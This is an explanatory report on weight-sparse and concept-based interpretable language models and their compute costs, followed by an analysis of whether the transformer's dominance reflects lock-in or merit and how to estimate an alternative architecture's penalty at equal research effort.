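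In Steerling-8B, concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a token's score. That figure includes both the labelled concepts and the unlabelled ones, which are three times as numerous and whose meaning a person still has to work out. Barbiero and colleagues analysed the released model without the unlabelled concepts and found that its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 labelled concepts. Restricting the model to 16 concepts, few enough for a person to inspect, made its predictions worse.

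## Weight-sparse transformers and the cost of sparse training

Steerling-8B's concept layer comes at the end of an otherwise ordinary transformer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead changed every weight matrix. They trained transformers with nearly all weights held at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections and people can read small parts of the computation directly. They estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense (ordinary) transformer of comparable capability. Most of the extra compute probably comes from multiplying by zeros on chips built for dense matrices. More research could reduce it, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones.

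### Training with most weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2, mostly with 8 layers and a width of 2,048, and are trained on Python code. After every update, the training procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. Training starts with a dense network, and the share of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again because the optimizer still computes an update for every weight.

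Gao and colleagues start from superposition, the hypothesis that a dense network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts. If this is right, a dense network approximates a much larger sparse network in which the concepts are separate. They try to train something like that larger network directly.

### Finding and measuring circuits

A circuit is the part of a network that performs a particular task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They then pruned the model for each task by attaching a switch to every node. A node can be a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one of the model's internal values. An optimizer turns off as many nodes as it can while keeping the loss on the task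 low. Each node that is off outputs its average value over the training text.

Circuit size is the number of edges, or nonzero weights between the nodes left after pruning, averaged over the tasks with a geometric mean. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. At about the same pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's. Pruning is sensitive to hyperparameters, and tuning them improved its results dramatically. Gao and colleagues searched over 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task, so they tuned pruning as much for the dense model as for the sparse one.

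Small circuits can still be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found smaller circuits in sparse models on two language tasks and a weaker effect on a third. But pruning also produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Some circuits also gave wrong answers on new prompts that the full model usually got right. Drori blames the pruning method and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile.

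Sparse models also do better on a test that doesn't use pruned circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time, had a language model describe the inputs on which the removal mattered, and checked the description on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from an OpenAI sparse model passed, compared with 0.4% for Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on more general text. The rates were 9.6% and 1.5% in a closer comparison between a sparse and a dense model that had the same architecture and were trained on the same stories.

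When the total number of weights is fixed, there is a tradeoff between capability and interpretability, because setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but raises the pretraining loss. When Gao and colleagues instead made the network larger and kept the number of nonzero weights constant, both capability and interpretability improved. They had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this as a challenge.

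### What the range of 100 to 1,000 compares

The range describes how much more compute a sparse model needs, for both training and running, than a dense model of similar capability, which Gao and colleagues measure by pretraining loss. It doesn't compare networks of the same size or with the same number of nonzero weights. They state the range in their discussion of limitations, without a calculation or the sparsity of the models. The extra compute must depend on sparsity, so no single figure could describe all their models.

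A simple formula gives a rough idea of where the penalty comes from. Let N be the sparse model's total number of weights, n the number that are nonzero, and M the number of weights in a dense model with the same loss. If both models train on the same number of tokens, and multiplying by a zero costs as much as multiplying by any other weight, the penalty is

N/M = (N/n) × (n/M).

The factor N/n comes from hardware and software, because a machine that skipped every zero with no overhead would remove it. The factor n/M combines the effect of poor optimisation with the capability lost to the sparsity constraint itself.

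In the OpenAI model that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, about 1 weight in 100 is nonzero, so N/n is about 100. A penalty of 100 to 1,000 would then put n/M between 1 and 10. For the sparsest models, N/n is about 1,000, which would put n/M between 0.1 and 1. A sparse model might need fewer nonzero weights than a dense one because it also stores information in which weights are nonzero. If the stated range applies to these models, multiplying by zeros accounts for at least two-thirds of the penalty on a logarithmic scale.

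### Hardware and software

Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its tensor cores, which multiply dense matrices in large, regular blocks, but only about 60 trillion on its other units. Scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks, so it is usually faster to use the tensor cores and multiply by all the zeros too. Gao and colleagues found that the other units were faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. If running time on those units is proportional to the number of nonzero weights, a finished model with 0.1% of its weights nonzero could run about ten times faster on them than on tensor cores.

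Training would gain much less from the same code. For each weight matrix, a training step does three multiplications of about equal size: one computes the layer's output, one passes the training signal back, and one computes the update to the weights. The weight update multiplies two dense matrices, so code that skips zero weights doesn't speed it up. The share of nonzero weights also stays above 1% for nearly all of the first half of training. Even if sparse code cut the time for the other two multiplications to zero in the second half, the run's matrix multiplications would still take two-thirds as long as they do now.

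Changes to the training method could raise this limit. Gao and colleagues suggest approximating the weight update, or choosing at only some steps which weights to keep. They also tried removing most of the weights in the first few steps and got a similar final loss, although they say gradual removal currently helps substantially. Faster code and better optimisation therefore depend on each other, and work on only one would save little.

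Part of this penalty exists because nobody has done the engineering. Gao and colleagues wrote faster code for some operations but decided against rebuilding their training system around it, because that would have slowed their experiments. Drori reports that his version of the training code, which also supports multiple GPUs, ran about 3 times faster than OpenAI's released code in his tests. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) introduces GPU code and a storage format for irregular sparsity in feed-forward layers. Sakana AI reports that these made models with billions of parameters more than 20% faster. But that code exploits zero activations rather than zero weights, so it is only indirect evidence that weight-sparse models could run faster.

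Even a chip designed for sparse models wouldn't remove the whole hardware penalty. It would have to send each weight separately to the right arithmetic circuit, and the wiring for this takes up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models of this kind can't match dense ones in operations per chip, however much work goes into the hardware.

### Optimisation problems

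Many neurons in the sparse models go dead: they stop contributing to the output but still use compute. Gao and colleagues tried to prevent this by making every neuron keep at least four nonzero weights. This raised the loss, and they aren't sure they would do it again. They suggest reinitialising dead neurons instead. They also think their procedure explores too few patterns of nonzero weights.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, used reinitialisation in a related design that has ordinary weights but only a few active neurons in each feed-forward layer. Every 1,000 steps, they gave new random weights to neurons that almost never fired. In their main model, where 8 of 8,192 neurons in a layer are active at a time, 3.5% were dead at the end of training. The share rose to 22.9% when they doubled the width. The technique seems useful, but it leaves some neurons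 dead, and nobody has shown how much compute it would save in a weight-sparse model.

The training recipe for weight-sparse models is also much less developed than the one for dense transformers. Sparser models need higher learning rates, so Gao and colleagues raised the rate as the number of nonzero weights fell. Without this change, removing weights gradually had no benefit, so a comparison that used a standard schedule would have missed the improvement. They also found a bug that removed some weights too abruptly, but kept it because fixing it seemed to make the models very slightly worse. These experiments are good evidence that the recipe can still be improved, but they measure changes in loss, which Gao and colleagues don't convert into compute.

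### The cost of the constraint itself

Some of the lost capability would remain even with perfect optimisation, because a network of the same size with fewer nonzero weights can represent fewer functions. Gao and colleagues' experiments can't separate this effect from that of poor optimisation, since both raise the loss as sparsity increases.

Korznikov and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much larger a model needs to be when its activations are sparse. Their main model had feed-forward layers 32 times as wide as the rest of the network, and it reached about the same loss on children's stories as a dense model whose feed-forward layers were 4 times as wide. Sparsity therefore required feed-forward layers 8 times as large, although the attention layers didn't grow. The sparse model's neurons were also easier to interpret. Descriptions written by a language model predicted when a neuron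 would fire with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for the dense model and 50% for guessing. Both models are tiny, and the factor of 8 could be quite different for sparse weights.

If superposition is the right explanation, much of the extra width is unavoidable, because separate concepts need separate neurons. Gao and colleagues propose combining sparse weights with mixture-of-experts, which could still reduce the compute this width requires because each token would use only part of the network. They also keep parts dense when people can already understand them, such as a table that predicts the next token from the current one alone. This table lowers the loss without making the rest of the network harder to interpret.

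Longer training is a less promising remedy. Gao and colleagues found that training on more tokens lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger, which sacrifices some of the interpretability that justified making the weights sparse.

### Small models and bridges

In a post announcing the paper, lead author Leo Gao (leogao, 2025) says that OpenAI will probably never be able to pretrain frontier models directly with this method. He mainly aims to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, roughly as capable as GPT-3, which could help researchers develop a general theory of how such systems think. In another post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls the expense of training "a terrible cost". He accepts the downside of having to pretrain a special model because doing so makes the circuits very clean.

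Gao and colleagues also want to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a four-layer sparse model together with bridges to an existing four-layer dense model. Each bridge is a pair of learned maps that translate between the two models' internal activations at the same layer. In the sparse model, they changed a channel that tracks which kind of quotation mark opened a string, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

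Bridges still require training a sparse model, so they don't avoid the penalty. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting the compute by training a bridged model only on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways around the inefficiency: extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models, and finding more efficient ways to train interpretable models.

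### Starting from a trained dense model

The largest measured saving so far comes from extracting sparse structure from an existing model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace each weight matrix of a trained model with the product of two sparse matrices, chosen so that the product gives nearly the same outputs on sample text. They then adjust the nonzero values. They applied the method to all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small and compared the result with a model they trained using OpenAI's approach.

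| Method | Training tokens | Nonzero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition only | 4.2 million | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| Decomposition and adjustment | 20.6 million | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse training | 2,884 million | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

The decomposed model reached the same loss with 140 times fewer tokens. On two of four tasks, its circuits were about as small as the sparsely trained model's. On the other two, switching off the sparsely trained model's circuits barely hurt performance, so pruning had missed the parts that model relied on. Switching off the decomposed model's circuits did hurt performance on those tasks.

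This doesn't mean that the compute penalty has fallen 140-fold. The token count leaves out GPT-2's original training, which is reasonable for explaining an existing model but not for building a new one. About a third of the weights were nonzero, compared with 1 in 100 or fewer in the OpenAI models, and the reduction might be smaller at that level of sparsity. Yan and colleagues also left out the activation sparsity that Gao and colleagues had found helpful, so their baseline may be weaker than the published method.

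The decomposition can at least be applied to much larger models. Yan and colleagues replaced a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B and again needed far less data than competing methods. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued training dense models with up to 7 billion parameters while penalising attention between tokens. The models matched their original pretraining loss with only about 0.4% of those connections, and circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. The weights stayed dense, however, so the circuits still pass through feed-forward layers whose neurons have thousands of connections.

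## Whether investment followed the better architecture or made it better

Weight-sparse transformers are inefficient largely because engineers designed today's chips for dense matrices. They did so because customers wanted to run dense networks, partly because those networks ran well on the chips customers already had. The transformer's lead over other architectures raises the same problem of cause and effect. Researchers may have invested in the transformer because it was already better, or their investment may have produced its lead.

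On the lock-in account, the transformer had an early advantage, perhaps small or accidental, that attracted users, software and chips, which widened its lead. On the merit account, researchers tried many designs and moved their effort to the one that worked best, so the unequal investment is partly a result of the architecture's quality. Both accounts predict that one architecture will have most of the research and the best scores. They differ on how an alternative would perform if it had received the same investment.

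### Arthur's model of competing technologies

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled people choosing between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. He showed that lock-in can happen even when everyone chooses sensibly. In the case of neural networks, the adopters are research teams, and the payoff is how good a result a team can expect with the recipes, code and chips that earlier work has produced.

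Suppose teams arrive one at a time and pick whichever architecture pays more at that moment. Half of them have a problem that suits architecture A, so A pays them 10 at first and B pays 8. For the other half, the numbers are reversed. Each earlier adoption of an architecture adds 0.1 to its payoff. A team whose problem suits B will still choose A if 8 + 0.1 n_A is greater than 10 + 0.1 n_B, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adoptions. That happens when

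n_A − n_B > 20.

Once A is 21 teams ahead, every later team chooses A, and its lead can only grow. Before either side gets that far ahead, the lead depends on the order in which teams happen to arrive, so it moves up and down like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. From an even start, one side eventually gets 21 ahead, after 441 teams on average, but nobody can predict which. If A starts with a lead of 10, it wins about 74% of the time.

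In this version neither architecture is better overall. Puffert, in *path dependence*, also gives figures from a second version, in which every adopter has the same payoffs:

| Earlier adoptions of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first team chooses A, because A yields 10 and B yields 4, and every later team does the same. After 90 teams, A yields 19 and B still yields 4, because nobody has worked on it. A benchmark would then show A far ahead. If both had been adopted 90 times, B would lead by 12, but if both had been adopted only 10 times, A would lead by 4. So even when both receive equal effort, which one ranks higher can depend on how much effort that is.

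### Whether people can avoid a bad lock-in

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that anyone who can foresee a better outcome has a reason to bring it about. The owner of B could pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money later. In the second example, paying the first 20 teams a total of 63 would make B as attractive to them as A, and later teams would choose B without being paid. If the owner waited until 90 teams had adopted A, the same strategy would require paying the next 50 teams a total of about 383.

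Liebowitz and Margolis accept that history often matters and that people sometimes regret choices that were reasonable given what they knew, but they doubt that people often stay with a technology when they know of a better one and could feasibly switch. The QWERTY typewriter keyboard is the standard example of lock-in, yet Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis found the supposedly superior Dvorak layout to be at most 2% to 6% more efficient. A neglected technology can easily get a better reputation than it deserves, because few people have tested it.

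Puffert replies that real cases of lock-in usually involve poor foresight. This seems right for neural networks, because a team can measure how an undeveloped architecture performs today but not how it would perform after years of work. Most architectures are also published openly, so nobody has much commercial reason to subsidise them. Exceptions include NXAI with the xLSTM and Guide Labs with Steerling-8B.

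The model also assumes that adoption never stops improving a technology. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), noted that two technologies can share the market if the improvements run out. Some of the transformer's improvements may have run out early. In the MIT study of LSTMs and transformers, updating four of the transformer's components saved far less compute than the original move from the LSTM. That study didn't measure improvements in code and chips, where the case for lock-in is stronger.

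### Chips and software

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. Networks with many layers became practical only after researchers started training them on graphics processors (GPUs), originally designed for video games. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

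Software can have a similar effect. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, describe how AI chips encourage engineers to write large, inflexible routines, called kernels, for familiar operations. Developers then build programming tools around those kernels. A researcher who wants an unfamiliar operation has to accept slow code or write a new kernel, and Barham and Isard argue that this discourages people from trying. Hooker cites Barham and Isard's experience with capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and Google's AI chips.

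Attention has benefited from a lot of software optimization. *The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn et al., 2025) reports that FlashAttention, a set of GPU routines, made attention 2 to 4 times faster than strong earlier code without changing its results. A later version, written for one generation of Nvidia chips, was another 1.5 to 2 times faster. An alternative architecture that takes three times as long to run as a transformer might be slower only because nobody has written comparable code for it. Designers of alternatives also change their architectures to suit the chips. Mamba-2, for example, is slightly less expressive than Mamba but trains much faster on current hardware.

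These examples show that tools affect which designs researchers can try, but they don't show that a better architecture than the transformer lost. Nobody knows whether capsule networks, run on chips that suited them, would have beaten ordinary ConvNets. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her argument to language models and warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion.

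Hooker's history also shows that lock-in isn't always permanent. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI research used symbolic methods, which represent knowledge as explicit rules. Those methods had suitable programming languages, LISP and Prolog, and several specialised computers of the 1980s and early 1990s were designed for them. Neural networks had neither, but they eventually became dominant, though decades later than they might have.

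### Signs that researchers moved to what worked

When the transformer appeared in 2017 as an alternative to the LSTM, the LSTM had been in use for 20 years, and Nvidia's software library already included a fast implementation of it. Large companies had also invested in the older design. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that companies published disproportionately often on several topics, including recurrent networks such as LSTMs. If accumulated investment had been decisive, language researchers would have stayed with the LSTM.

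The hardware lottery could also explain the switch, because the transformer suited parallel chips better, but researchers had a good reason to leave the plain LSTM whatever chips they used. The MIT study counted operations, which removes the direct effect of chip speed, and the plain LSTM still needed many times the transformer's compute. The plain LSTM's inefficiency doesn't explain why so few researchers worked on better recurrent networks afterwards. The xLSTM and Apple's adapted LSTM later reached lower losses than the transformers they were compared with, and an earlier effort might have produced such designs sooner.

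Researchers also kept looking for replacements for attention. Fichtl and colleagues review many attempts, some of which failed for reasons that had little to do with tuning. The Linformer, an early design, can't be used in the usual models that generate text from left to right. The Performer does worse at generating text than at filling in missing words. Large tests of transformer variants by Google and Tencent also suggest that tuning doesn't explain all the failures, although their shared training recipes favoured the standard design.

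### How correcting for effort can hide merit

If good early results attract effort, effort is partly an effect of the architecture. Statisticians call such a variable a mediator because the architecture influences it and it influences the score. Removing the whole contribution of effort also removes part of the architecture's effect on the score.

The error can be large enough to hide a real advantage. Suppose architecture A scores 80 after 20 units of research effort and architecture B scores 60 after 10. Each unit actually adds 1 point, so with equal effort A would lead by 10. An analyst who doesn't know this sees that A had 10 more units of effort and scored 20 points higher, and infers that each unit adds 2 points. The analyst then adds 20 points to B's score to make up for the missing effort, which puts both architectures at 80.

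The re-tuning studies avoid this mistake because they tune the neglected model further and measure the effect. Melis and colleagues, for example, measured how much the LSTM gained from a better hyperparameter search. But nobody can run the equivalent experiment for a decade of work by a whole field, so estimates at that scale have to rely on assumptions about how much that work improved the architecture.

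Even an accurate correction for unequal tuning can hide how easy each architecture is to tune. A transformer learned the associative recall task at a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba learned it only in a narrow range. This difference disappears from the scores if researchers search until they find a good rate for each model, but remains if they give each model only five trials. The longer search is a better test of what the models can do, though a team that can run only five trials would be better guided by the shorter one.

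### How concentrated research has become

Klinger and colleagues examined whether AI research topics showed signs of lock-in. They took the AI papers from an archive of 1.84 million preprints, used an algorithm to sort their abstracts into topics, and measured the topics' diversity each year. On two of their three measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The third measure, which ignores how evenly the papers are spread among topics, mostly levelled off earlier.

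Research involving companies was less diverse on every measure when Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015. When they compared 188 organisations and adjusted for the number of papers, most estimates were in the same direction, but many were too uncertain to be very informative. Some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, had some of the least diverse research in the data, as did Google and Microsoft.

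This is only indirect evidence about architectures. The topics include medical scans, recommendation systems and privacy. Researchers could use transformers for all of them, so architectures could become less diverse while topics became more diverse. The data also end in August 2020, before much of the growth in large language models. The stagnation started in the year the transformer was published, which is probably too early for the transformer to have caused it.

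Counting architectures directly wouldn't settle the question either, because we would expect research to concentrate on a few of them whether investment followed the better architecture or made it better. Klinger and colleagues cite economic models in which researchers concentrate too heavily on the leading technology. Continuing to develop an alternative benefits everyone, but the people who do the work receive only a small part of the benefit. So a field could correctly identify the best current architecture and still spend too little on the others.

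### What the adoption of hybrids tests

Developers aren't completely locked in to attention, since several have replaced it in some layers of large models. Fichtl and colleagues describe Jamba, a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers with 52 billion parameters. It performed about as well as Llama 2 70B and processed text about three times as fast as comparable models. MiniMax-01 uses full attention only in every eighth layer and a linear-time form of attention in the others, and it was competitive with GPT-4o when it was released. Nvidia, whose chips run most transformers, developed the Nemotron-H hybrids. Falcon-H1 and Olmo Hybrid are further examples.

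A single release doesn't show that a developer has switched permanently. But because these models were expensive to train, they are good evidence that well-funded teams will give up most of their attention layers when they expect to benefit. The benefit is clearest on long texts, where full attention needs the most computation.

Hybrids are a weaker test of whether developers are locked in to the rest of the transformer, because they usually keep its feed-forward layers, normalisation and tokenizer, and they run on the same chips. In Arthur's second example, after 90 adoptions of A, a completely separate B is worth 4 to the next team and A is worth 19, so no team will choose B. If B could reuse the benefits of 60 of those adoptions, it would be worth 22, and the next team would switch without a subsidy. Lock-in could therefore be strong against designs that share little with the transformer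 and weak against hybrids.

The attention layers that remain are some evidence of attention's merit. MiniMax kept them because linear attention alone was poor at retrieval, which fits the theoretical limits on recall from a fixed-size state.

### What counts as an intrinsic cost

Whether an alternative architecture's disadvantage is intrinsic or due to neglect depends on what the person asking can change. A team that has to train a model this year can't redesign its chips or wait for better training methods, so slow code and difficult tuning are real disadvantages, and a benchmark that includes them is a fair guide. Someone deciding which research to fund can change many of these conditions, and should treat as fixed only the problems that further research couldn't remove.

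| Cost | What would reduce it |
|---|---|
| Narrow range of good learning rates | Finer searches, better initialisation and scaling rules |
| Slow code for unfamiliar operations | New kernels |
| Chips that suit other operations | New chips, or a design that suits existing ones |
| Limited recall from a fixed-size state | A larger state or some attention layers |

Only the last of these is inherent in the design, since both remedies change the architecture. The others result from the current state of research, but removing them can still be expensive. Hooker estimated that developing a next-generation chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. Chip makers also invest only if they expect more than three years of use, which favours designs that already have many users. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence this by writing algorithms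 and software for hardware that isn't yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build it.

Part of the mismatch between an architecture and the chips it runs on may be permanent, as Gao and colleagues expect for weight-sparse models. A funder would need to distinguish this part from the part that exists because nobody has built a chip suited to the architecture.

Arthur concluded that small subsidies don't help a technology once its rival is locked in. In his second example, a grant that paid ten teams to work on B would raise B's payoff from 4 to 7. The eleventh team would still choose A, whose payoff is 19, and later reviewers might wrongly conclude that B had been given a fair chance.

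## Estimating the penalty at equal research effort

A funder deciding whether to support a neglected architecture needs to know how well it would perform after as much work as its rival has had. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can estimate it in at least five ways. All five replace the missing work with something measurable, which biases the estimate.

### The missing quantity

Let L(A, C, E) be the lowest loss that architecture A reaches with training compute C after research effort E. Call the incumbent T and the alternative B, and let E_T and E_B be the effort each has received so far. The observed penalty is the number P_obs for which

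L(B, P_obs × C, E_B) = L(T, C, E_T).

The matched-effort penalty, P_match, has the same effort on both sides:

L(B, P_match × C, E) = L(T, C, E).

If E equals E_T, the right-hand sides of the two equations are identical, so B reaches the same loss in both. It needs P_obs × C operations with its present effort and P_match × C with the incumbent's. Therefore

P_match = P_obs / g,

where g is the factor by which B's compute requirement would fall if its research effort rose from E_B to E_T.

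This formula is exact, but g is unknown because the work hasn't happened. To estimate g from the incumbent's history, an analyst has to assume three things:

- B would gain as much from a given amount of effort as T did.
- Some common unit of effort shows how far B lags behind T.
- The gain is the same at every scale of interest.

An analyst can also compare the two architectures at the alternative's lower level of effort, E_B. The penalty is then P_obs / h, where h is the incumbent's gain as its effort rose from E_B to E_T. That gain has already happened, so researchers can measure it. The two estimates agree only if g equals h. In Arthur's second example of competing technologies, which technology is better would depend on the level of effort used for the comparison.

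### Units of effort

Research effort has no agreed unit. Trials are easy to count, but they differ in running time. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) gave a logistic regression and a small ConvNet 50 trials each at classifying the sentiment of sentences in *Show Your Work*. The logistic regression took 1.56 seconds to train on an ordinary processor, and the ConvNet took 39 seconds on a GPU. In the time the ConvNet needed for 50 trials, the logistic regression could have had 1,250. Dodge and colleagues also note that past experience has narrowed the ranges people search for popular models, and that nobody can usually measure how much this helps.

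Search compute measures the trials researchers ran but not the time they spent thinking. Papers leave out most failures, and researcher-years are hard to reconstruct, as in the modded-nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small transformer to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked contestants how long they had worked on particular improvements and asked a language model to estimate the same from the code. For one improvement, the contestant reported 40 hours and the language model estimated about 7.

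*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) calls it "nearly impossible" to quantify the tuning behind a new training algorithm. Someone might try 1,000 methods on a few tasks, keep the one that works, and truthfully report that it needed little tuning, even though selecting it was a kind of tuning. The same can happen with architectures.

### Equal search budgets

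The most direct method is to give both architectures the same number of hyperparameter trials. Researchers usually compare the best run of each, but the best run depends partly on luck and doesn't show what a smaller search would have found. Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting the expected best result after n trials, for every n up to the number run.

Suppose the trials use independent random settings, and let V be the score of one trial. The probability that all n trials score at most v is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The expected best score is therefore

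E[best of n] = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ),

where the sum runs over all possible scores v. Researchers can estimate the probabilities from the trials they have already run, so the curve requires no extra training. The derivation doesn't cover adaptive searches, such as the one that Melis and colleagues used on LSTMs, because there each trial depends on the earlier ones.

On the sentiment test, logistic regression had higher expected accuracy than the ConvNet for budgets below about 10 trials, but the ConvNet did better with larger budgets. After 50 trials, the best accuracy was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the ConvNet. Researchers with different budgets could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which model is better.

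The original estimate is slightly too low. Suppose three trials scored 60, 70 and 80, and we want the expected best of two. The formula averages over all nine ordered pairs, including pairs that use the same trial twice, and gives 74.4. The three pairs of different trials have an average best of 76.7. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the formula underestimates the expected best whenever n is above 1 and scores vary. They recommend averaging over all sets of n different trials.

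This bias can reverse a ranking. In simulations based on real document classifiers, Tang and colleagues compared an LSTM with a simpler network that was easier to tune. With 25 trials, the original estimate ranked the simpler network higher for n from 20 to 25, although the LSTM's true expected score was higher. Such an error could easily disadvantage an alternative architecture that works well only with a few settings.

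The curves can also show how unequal earlier effort was. Dodge and colleagues re-tuned four models from a paper on textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The simplest baseline needed 2 trials to match its published score in expectation, while the model introduced in that paper needed 20. All four substantially exceeded their published scores with a larger search.

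To turn such curves into a compute penalty, a team would repeat the search at several training budgets and find how much more compute the alternative needs to reach the same expected loss. But giving each architecture n new trials equalises only the new effort. The incumbent keeps its earlier recipe and search ranges, so the estimate usually still overstates the alternative's penalty.

The choice of search range alone can change results a lot. Dahl and colleagues compared a broad search range for one optimizer with a narrower range inside it. With 20 trials, the narrow range gave better results on all eight tasks. On ImageNet, a ViT's error was 1.3 points lower than a ResNet-50's with the narrow range and 0.7 points lower with the broad one. These gaps are approximate because one published median lies outside its interquartile range.

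The measured gap between two architectures can also depend on the number of tuning trials. Dahl and colleagues tested two transformers that differ only in where they normalise values, running 100 random trials of each on a translation task. With the AdamW optimizer, the best runs differed by 0.5 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. When the team resampled the trials in groups of 20, the average gap was 1.4 points. The smaller search exaggerated the disadvantage of the weaker design, which was more sensitive to tuning.

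### An early version of the incumbent

Researchers can rebuild an early, undeveloped version of the incumbent, train it and the present alternative on the same data, and measure the penalty. This estimates the penalty at the alternative's level of effort, P_obs / h, without guessing how a developed alternative would perform.

For example, in the MIT study of LSTMs and transformers, the LSTM has a penalty of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, and the retro transformer has a penalty of 1.33. Dividing the first by the second gives the LSTM a penalty of about 5.9 relative to the retro transformer. If the retro transformer had received about as much research effort as the LSTM, that would be the LSTM's penalty at equal effort for that loss.

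That condition is doubtful. The retro transformer's recent optimizer and settings make the LSTM's penalty look too high, but a comparison with a real transformer from 2017 would make it look too low, because researchers had already been working on LSTMs for 20 years by then.

When the incumbent has improved quickly, the estimated penalty can depend mostly on which version of it is used for comparison. The speedrun's starting code took 45 minutes, and the record had fallen to 77 seconds by June 2026. An alternative that needed 90 minutes on the same chips would have a training-time penalty of 2 against the starting code and 70 against the later record. To choose between these figures, an analyst has to decide which point in the transformer's history matches the alternative's current state of development. That requires a common unit of research effort, which nobody has.

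### Carrying the incumbent's improvements over

Researchers can also apply the incumbent's improvements to the alternative. They list the changes that helped the incumbent, adapt those that have an equivalent in the alternative, re-tune, and measure how much less compute the alternative needs. The step from ResNet to ConvNeXt is the best-known example in vision. This method measures part of g directly instead of assuming it.

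The speedrun's history gives some idea of how much borrowing can achieve. In an earlier note, METR (2026) sorted the contest's first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster, by the source of each idea. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, ideas that contestants had adapted contributed 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest contributed 1.6. Most of the gain therefore came from existing research, although one of the inventions, the Muon optimizer, was later used to train very large models.

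But all of this borrowing took place between transformers. An LSTM could probably use Muon, since it also has large weight matrices, and it could certainly use faster data loading. It couldn't use FlexAttention, an attention library that made the contest's model 30% faster, or Paired Head Attention, which one of the contestants invented.

The method overstates the penalty when the alternative needs improvements of its own, because nobody looks for them. If the borrowed parts account for most of the performance, the method understates the penalty, since the result may be a hybrid that keeps little of the alternative's design. Multiplying published gains instead of running the experiment is even less reliable, because changes can save far less together than their separate gains suggest, as happened in the MIT study's ablations.

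Borrowing also complicates equal-effort comparisons. METR estimated that an original change to the speedrun took about eight times as much work per 1% of improvement as a copied one. Researchers working on a later alternative can copy what the incumbent's researchers had to invent, so the same number of hours might improve the alternative more than it improved the incumbent, even if the two designs are equally good.

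### Extrapolating from the speedrun

If researchers knew how much effort each improvement took, they could plot both architectures' progress against cumulative effort, fit a curve to each and compare the curves at equal effort. The speedrun is an unusually good source for one such curve because the chips, text and target loss of 3.28 are fixed, while contestants can change the architecture, optimizer, settings and code. The contest also keeps the code for every record.

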